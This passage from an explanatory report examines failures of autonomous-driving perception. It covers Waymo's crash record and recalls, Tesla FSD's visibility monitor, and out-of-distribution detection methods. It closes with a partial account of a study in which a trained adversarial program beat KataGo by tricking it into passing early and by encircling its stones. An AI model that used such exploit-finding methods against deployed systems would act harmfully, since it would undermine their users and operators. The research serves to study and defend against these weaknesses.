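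Such methods were slow to become standard. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) reports that most networks for dividing lidar data into objects still assumed a fixed list of classes and failed to detect anything else. Its remedy uses evidential learning, in which a network estimates how much evidence it has for each class. In the usual form of the method, with K classes and evidence eₖ for class k,

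uncertainty = K / (K + e₁ + e₂ + … )

With three classes and no evidence for any of them, the uncertainty is 3 / 3 = 1. With 27 units of evidence for "vehicle" and none for the other two classes, it is 3 / 30 = 0.1. Softmax confidences always add up to 1, so they cannot show this difference directly. The 2025 method also trains the network to assign high uncertainty to unknown objects, and it outperformed earlier methods on two driving datasets.

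Even when a car can detect unknown objects, engineers still have to decide how it should respond to them. If it brakes for every unidentified cluster of points, it will sometimes brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, the kind of false alarm that led Uber to suppress braking.

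## Waymo's robotaxis in scenes that are rare

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe had an employee behind the wheel. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer crashes than people would have had over the same distance. Yet the cars have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes, and in November 2026 California banned them from its freeways.

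### The crash record

Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, for passenger vehicles on similar roads. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to police.

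On this basis, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77) and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows the main types of injury crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
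| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human benchmark would be about a third lower, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% below it. The improvement is smallest in rear-end crashes, which the driver in front often cannot prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from several driverless operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind.

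Waymo's staff produce these figures, and a peer-reviewed version by Kusano and colleagues covered the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough for a police report, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, that is only about 64 crashes, but it is enough to show a difference, because allowing for chance puts the true rate between about 1.0 and 1.6. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for recent cars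 with driver-assistance features.

Critics question whether the comparisons are fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Jacobs notes that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. Waymo's cars also tend to use slower streets. Half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

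Empty cars also affect the injury figures. In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 28%, compared with 66% of crashes in human-driven cars. But about half the driverless cars were empty, and among those with passengers the figure was 44%. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Airbag deployments should depend less on how many people are on board, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which airbags deployed.

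Accounting for these objections could shrink Waymo's estimated advantage, but company data, an outside study and insurance claims all show one. Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than the average driver on the city streets they serve.

### How many miles it takes to prove a low death rate

Deaths are much harder to measure, because American drivers cause or suffer only about one per 100 million miles. Suppose a car's true rate is λ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently. The probability of seeing none in n miles is

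Pr(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

If this probability is below 5%, a run of n miles without a death is good evidence that the true rate is lower than λ. Setting it equal to 5% gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning in 2016 to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

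So a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that average.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove away, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the national average includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads.

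Serious injuries are common enough to allow a clearer comparison. Human drivers would have been in about 57 crashes with a serious injury or death over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo was in about three. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is probably below 0.03 such crashes per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

Both calculations assume that the rate stays constant, but Waymo regularly changes the software. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would normally replace it long before then.

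### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it. NHTSA says the car passed close to children getting off. By December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that one allegedly happened while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day.

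Waymo explained the failure in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses, so recognition had worked at least well enough to trigger the right first response. But the software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes wrongly predicted that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the rule made the car drive on.

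The change had also made an old rule dangerous. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles provided no evidence about an interaction that first appeared in the September release.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of its way. It reported no collisions linked to the fault. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, though his statement included no failure rate for either.

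But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that Austin issued another citation after the fix. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a different kind of failure there in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Because a person supplied the wrong label this time, correcting the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are not a demanding benchmark here.

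In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says most of the incidents happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March.

Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled, so the failure rate could have fallen sharply even if most incidents came later. However, the months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Measuring the improvement would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. The later incidents show that the update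 did not end the violations, and NHTSA has yet to determine their causes.

### A power cut and flooded roads

When software cannot continue safely, it needs a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a person. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions the shutdown only briefly and gives no cause, so it is unclear from that account whether recognition, prediction or the choice of action failed. Stopping may be the safest response for a single car, but when many cars stop in the same city, they cause problems for everyone else. San Francisco officials had previously complained that robotaxis blocked emergency vehicles, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

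On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The software had therefore recognised the hazard but responded wrongly.

A camera or lidar can detect a wet surface more easily than it can measure the water's depth, so the software may not have been able to determine whether the water was dangerous. But driving into deep water is much worse than stopping for a puddle, so even a low probability of danger justifies stopping, as it does when an object might be a pedestrian. Slowing down helps if it gives the sensors time for a better view, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water. The filing doesn't give the probabilities Waymo's software used or how it weighted the possible harms.

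The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo first responded by narrowing the operating domain, using weather limits and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that a company spokesperson called the problem "an area of improvement" and stressed that Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week.

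A weather limit can start protecting passengers within hours, without training the software to handle water. But it only works if the company can predict which roads will flood. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first limits had apparently not been enough.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told reporters beforehand that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Most freeway driving consists of following a lane among vehicles moving in the same direction. Roadworks are an exception, because workers are on foot where cars normally drive at full speed.

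Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two groups of failures. In six separate events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, so this was at least partly a recognition failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The cause could therefore be a recognition error, a poor decision, or both.

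Elliot Slade, who rode a Waymo through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite signs, flashing lights and police in the distance.

Waymo stopped freeway rides on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. The recall's software update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and give remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the update by 29 June.

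On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes Waymo's reply that the Highway 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. Neither the company's statement nor the department's identifies which stage of the software failed.

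The DMV says the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. The update therefore did not cover every closure the cars would meet, though it may have made such failures less frequent. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

Waymo's published safety comparison includes none of these freeway failures because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes, not cases where a car drives past roadworkers without hitting anyone. According to the report on Waymo's Phoenix data, federal records show no incidents there related to freeway construction, although the recall filing lists six.

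### The long tail

A few situations, such as following another car or waiting at a red light, make up most driving. The rest is an enormous variety of rare situations. Engineers call this the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations from most to least frequent. Because a network's training examples come from ordinary driving, they may include millions of red lights but only a handful of flooded roads.

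An example with invented numbers shows why repairing one situation at a time becomes slow. In it, rare scenes fall into four groups. A car meets a scene from each group once every 10,000 miles, so it meets some rare scene every 2,500 miles. Engineers repair the groups in order, starting with the group whose individual scenes are most frequent.

| Kinds of scene in the group | How often each kind occurs | Distance between unrepaired scenes after this repair |
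|---|---|---|
| 100 | once in 1 million miles | 3,333 miles |
| 1,000 | once in 10 million miles | 5,000 miles |
| 10,000 | once in 100 million miles | 10,000 miles |
| 100,000 | once in 1 billion miles | none left |

The first 100 repairs remove a quarter of the problem. The second quarter takes 1,000 repairs, and the third takes 10,000. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, about Waymo's recent pace, would meet each kind of scene in the last group once every five years on average. Engineers would have little chance to collect examples, let alone check that a repair worked.

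This calculation is too pessimistic if one repair helps with many scenes. Training a network to recognise cones in one city may help it recognise them in others, and a rule to slow down near any possible roadworks covers closures that no engineer has seen. The calculation is too optimistic if repairs interfere with one another, as when Waymo's new prediction method made its cars drive past school buses. Public records show both limited repairs and harmful side effects, but they don't show how many failures the updates prevented.

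Rarity explains only part of Waymo's trouble. School buses stop along the same streets every school morning, and their lights and stop arms are standardised so that drivers will recognise them. Tekedra Mawakana, the company's other chief executive, called the Atlanta school-bus incident an "edge case", according to Baron, but the unusual part was the combination of a stopped bus, a prediction that the car was blocking it and a rule to get out of the way. Common elements can combine into rare scenes, which lengthens the tail considerably. With 100 features that may each be present or absent, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

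### Why the average cannot certify a rare scene

A fleet's crash rate is an average weighted by how often each scene occurs, like the test score of the invented day-and-night detector. A very rare scene hardly affects the rate, however badly the cars handle it.

Waymo's cars could have an excellent overall record even if they always failed in a particular rare scene. Suppose they met that scene once in 10 million miles, mishandled it every time and caused a serious injury one time in ten. Over 271 million miles, they would meet it about 27 times and cause two or three serious crashes. Waymo actually had about three, so the total would be nearly six, still about 90% fewer than the 57 expected from human drivers.

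Even a perfect record in the scene would prove little. The rule of three also applies to encounters, so if a car handles m independent encounters without failing, its failure rate is below about 3 / m with 95% confidence. For 27 encounters without a failure, that means below 11%. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 encounters without a failure, which would require 3 billion miles of ordinary driving if the scene occurs once in 10 million miles.

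Engineers can gather encounters faster by staging them on a closed course or by sending cars with human drivers to real roadworks. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. But 300 successes at closures with clear signs and evenly spaced cones would not guarantee success at one with missing signs or scattered cones. And if engineers change the software after a failure, they have to start counting again, because the earlier successes came from the old version.

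## Tesla's driving software and the problem of noticing that it cannot see

A car does not have to cope with every rare scene if it can detect when its perception is failing and slow down or hand over to a person in time. A runtime monitor checks a model in use and signals when its output is unreliable. Tesla has put one in millions of cars, and NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether it works in glare, fog and dust.

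Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains legally in charge. NHTSA has not found a defect, and its letters to Tesla refer to an "alleged defect".

### The investigation

NHTSA began its investigation with four crashes. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes.

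One of the nine was fatal, but accounts of the injuries differ. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports a deadly crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person and one death, so the fatal crash may be one of the two.

FSD used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when Tesla began switching to cameras alone. Tesla then added a "degradation detection system" to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

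Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, since an affected crash might still have happened. These cases don't show how often the new monitor fails, because investigators picked them after something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor warned drivers in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

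Tesla maintains that cameras are enough. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that FSD can operate in all conditions. The company also points to its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Like Waymo's figures, these are averages over all weather, so a serious weakness in fog might not show up in them.

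On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of them. Much of the reply may stay secret, since NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) withholds an earlier response in full. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in October 2026, reports no outcome for EA26002. No later decision by NHTSA is known.

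### Four signals a monitor can use

A monitor calculates a number from the network's input, output or internal features, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. The details of Tesla's monitor are not public, but researchers have studied four main kinds of signal.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever the network's highest confidence score falls below a threshold, such as 0.6. This catches many doubtful cases but misses those in which the network is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile recogniser was.

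A second signal, the energy score, uses the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on before the softmax formula turns them into confidences:

energy = −ln( e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

Low energy suggests a familiar input. Raw scores of 10, 4 and 4 produce the same softmax confidences as −10, −16 and −16, but the first set has an energy of about −10 and the second about +10. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the method in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) and tested it with a network trained on CIFAR-10. When the threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the energy score missed 33% of the unfamiliar ones, while softmax confidence missed 51%. The energy score still fails if an unfamiliar input produces very high raw scores, which can happen far from the training data.

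The monitor can also measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. With φ for the list of features, μ for their average in training and Σ for the matrix that describes how they vary together, one common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √( (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from their training averages, relative to how much those features usually vary. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in training, and a new image differs from the average by 2 in each. The differences are 1 and 4 standard deviations, so the distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1.

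The fourth signal is disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, which their average confidence can hide. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 have the same average as three probabilities of 0.5, but the wide spread suggests that the training data did not settle the question. Running several networks takes more computing power, which is limited in a car.

### How many false alarms a driver would get

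Engineers can make any of these monitors catch more failures by moving its threshold, but it will then also raise more false alarms. A common measure for comparing monitors is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers, including the one on energy scores, instead set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs and report how many unfamiliar ones the monitor misses.

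A rate that looks good in a paper can be unusable in a car. Suppose a driver uses the software for an hour a day, the monitor makes one independent judgement every ten seconds, or 360 a day, and each alarm hands control to the driver. The last column assumes 3.2 million such cars.

| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Needless handovers per driver | Needless handovers per day, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
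| 5% | 18 a day | 58 million |
| 1% | 3 or 4 a day | 11.5 million |
| 0.1% | one every 3 days | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | one every 4 weeks | 115,000 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most alarms would be false. If the cameras fail in one of every 36,000 judgements, or once in 100 hours, the monitor raises about 36 false alarms for every real one. A driver who has had 36 needless warnings is likely to respond slowly to the next. Waiting for a second alarm before alerting the driver would remove many false ones, but at 67 mph the car travels 30 metres during each second of delay.

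NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off in its July letter. The agency requests details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms would be one reason to soften a warning, but Tesla's reason is not public.

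### Why no monitor comes with a general guarantee

More training data cannot always solve the problem. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a detector trained only on familiar examples can learn to spot unfamiliar ones. They call the task learnable if the detector's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows, for any unfamiliar inputs within an allowed range. They proved that the task is not learnable when that range is unrestricted.

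In an invented example, each input is a single brightness value, and familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Once the system is in use, half of all inputs are unfamiliar. In world A, the unfamiliar inputs lie between 0 and 0.2. In world B, they lie between 0.2 and 0.4, where some familiar inputs also lie.

| Rule | Errors in world A | Errors in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything below 0.2 | 0% | 50% |
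| Flag everything below 0.4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The first rule is the best possible in world A and the second in world B. But the training examples are the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to determine which world the detector is in. In one of the two worlds, even a compromise between the rules will be at least 9 percentage points worse than the best rule, however many familiar examples the detector is trained on.

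Fang and his co-authors also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors is too limited. Their proofs that detection can be learned assume extra conditions, such as a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap and a sufficiently flexible family of detectors.

The theorem shows that no monitor can be guaranteed to catch everything strange, but that is no excuse for a monitor that misses glare. Fog, glare and dust are common on the road, and a car maker can collect examples of them and train a monitor to recognise them. In its letter, NHTSA asks how many such examples Tesla used.

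### Why fog is harder to flag than a strange object

A new object, such as an overturned boat on the road, often produces unusual features in the network, which a monitor can flag. A familiar car in fog is harder to flag, partly because engineers train networks to recognise cars in any light. That training may lead the network to discard the lighting information a monitor needs.

Fog also has no clear boundary. Light haze makes an image unusual without making the network wrong, so a monitor that flags every unusual image will raise many false alarms. What it needs to detect is the point at which the network starts missing things, and that depends on distance. In uniform fog, an object's contrast with its background falls as

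contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

where β measures the density of the fog. If contrast drops to 5% at 150 metres, β is 0.02. A car 20 metres ahead then keeps 67% of its contrast, while one at 110 metres keeps only 11%. At 67 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 110 metres to stop. The nearby road can therefore look clear while a car at the stopping distance has almost disappeared.

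The worst case is an object the detector misses completely, because a detector assigns confidence scores only to the objects it finds, and a missed car has none. If glare hides a stopped car, the image may look much like an empty road, and several networks may all miss the car. This fits the crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, although NHTSA has not published the camera data that would confirm this explanation.

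General-purpose image networks may give monitors better features. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used such networks to turn driving images into features, modelled how the features of the training images were distributed, and flagged new images that were unlikely under that distribution. This detected both new objects and changed conditions, such as lighting, better than existing methods. It also identified images on which other driving models were likely to make errors, which matters more in practice than whether an image is unusual. But a benchmark of stored images does not show whether a warning would reach a driver in time.

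### Refusing to answer

In selective prediction, a network with a monitor can withhold its answer when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of inputs the network answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Suppose a network makes 60 errors on 1,000 images. If it withholds its answers on the 100 images with the lowest confidence, and 42 of the errors are among them, it makes 18 errors on the other 900. Coverage is 90%, and selective risk falls from 6% to 2%.

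A system that gives no answer when it would be unreliable may answer less often when conditions change. If the invented day-and-night detector rejected all night images, it would keep its 98% accuracy, but a customer who used it at night half the time would get no answer half the time. A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled, but a car is still moving when its software gives no answer about what is ahead, so withholding an answer is only safe if the car has a safe fallback.

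Conformal prediction is a less drastic option. The network gives a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. Engineers take n labelled examples that the network did not train on, and for each one calculate

score = 1 − confidence in the true label

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.15. An image with confidences of 0.70 for "vehicle", 0.20 for "bicycle" and 0.10 for "pedestrian" would get the set "vehicle or bicycle", and the car could prepare for both.

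The guarantee holds even if the confidences are badly calibrated. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. Under distribution shift, the places are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all images. If 5% of images show night scenes, the sets could miss the true label for 8% of day images and 48% of night images and still miss only 10% overall. If half the images were taken at night, the same error rates would give 28% overall.

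*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a way to correct for this during use. The method makes later sets larger whenever a set misses the true label and slightly smaller after each success, so that over time the share of misses approaches the target. But it requires the true label after each prediction, and it enlarges the sets only after a miss, which for a car in fog may already have caused a crash.

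Robotics researchers have used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should stop. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained monitors for robot arms using only successful runs, and set the alarm threshold by how much the monitor's signal varied in other successful runs. Their monitor detected failures more accurately and sooner than earlier monitors. This method guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful runs, but not on missed failures. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) learned from both successful and failed runs, using the internal features of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It outperformed other detectors on tasks it was not trained on. Stopping a robot arm on a table usually does little harm, so false alarms are far more tolerable there than in a car on a freeway.

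### Radar and lidar

All these monitors rely on the same camera image as the network they check. A second kind of sensor can show directly that the camera has missed something. If the radar detects an object 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an open road, at least one of them is wrong, however confident the camera's network is.

Car radar works well in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long, are much longer than fog droplets are wide. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that poor visibility has little effect on either radar or lidar. That is fair for radar but overstates how well lidar works in such conditions. Lidar works well in the dark, but fog and dust scatter its laser light.

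Suppose a camera misses 10% of vehicles in glare and a radar misses 5%. If they fail independently, both miss the same vehicle only 0.5% of the time. Any shared cause of failure raises that figure. The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of cases, a car that brakes when either sensor reports one will brake needlessly in about 2% of cases. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it almost never brakes needlessly, but it misses 14.5% of vehicles, more than it would with the camera alone.

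Musk's argument for dropping radar concerns this kind of conflict. He said publicly that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. The concern is reasonable, because ordinary car radar locates objects less precisely than a camera. But in private messages to Fred Lambert, which Lambert's website Electrek published, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says such radars are now widely available.

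NHTSA wants to know more about the internal document in that headline, which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, believes the document almost certainly shows that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but admits it does not know the contents. If Electrek is right, the document would be evidence that Tesla knew of the weakness. It would not show whether radar could have prevented any of the nine crashes.

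### Handing over to the driver

A correct alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 67 mph, the car travels 90 metres in that time and another 64 while braking hard, so the alert must come at least 154 metres before an obstacle. In fog with 150 metres of visibility, the driver could not yet see the obstacle at that distance. Drivers using FSD should need less time because they are supposed to be watching the road already. But NHTSA says that those in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not see properly or that they had to step in.

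Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that drivers are paying attention. According to Digital Trends, the owner's manual says this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can blind the outside cameras and, because drivers put on sunglasses, also disable the check on whether they are ready to take over. In the October 2026 crash, a Tesla drove through a closed stretch of freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that it was on, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part.

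Slowing down as soon as visibility drops makes a handover much safer. At 34 mph, the same three-second response and hard braking take about 61 metres instead of 154, well within what a driver can see in that fog. Slowing gradually also makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the driver loses a little time instead of suddenly having to take control.

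## The Go program beaten by positions it had not learned

Unlike the fog and glare that can blind a car, an opponent can search for situations that a program handles badly and then create them. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human, yet in 2022 it lost almost every game to an opponent that a novice could beat.

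In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling all of them.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network's policy output gives each possible move a probability of being good, and its value output estimates the chance of winning. The search then explores possible continuations. David Wu, KataGo's developer, described the method in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Each pass through the search, called a visit, starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of

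V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average winning estimate for the positions already explored through that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all moves at that point, and c is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves that the policy rates as probable and returns most often to those that lead to high winning estimates. Each visit normally ends with the network evaluating one new position.

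KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its policy towards the moves its search selected and its value estimate towards the final result of the game. Its training positions therefore come almost entirely from games against itself.

Search can correct a wrong estimate if it reaches later positions that the network evaluates correctly. But if every position offers three plausible moves, ten million visits can cover all continuations only 14 moves deep. KataGo searches further along promising lines, but it relies on the same network to identify them.

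### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the weights.

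When KataGo used little or no search, the first attacker could trick it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late.

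The table shows the new attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
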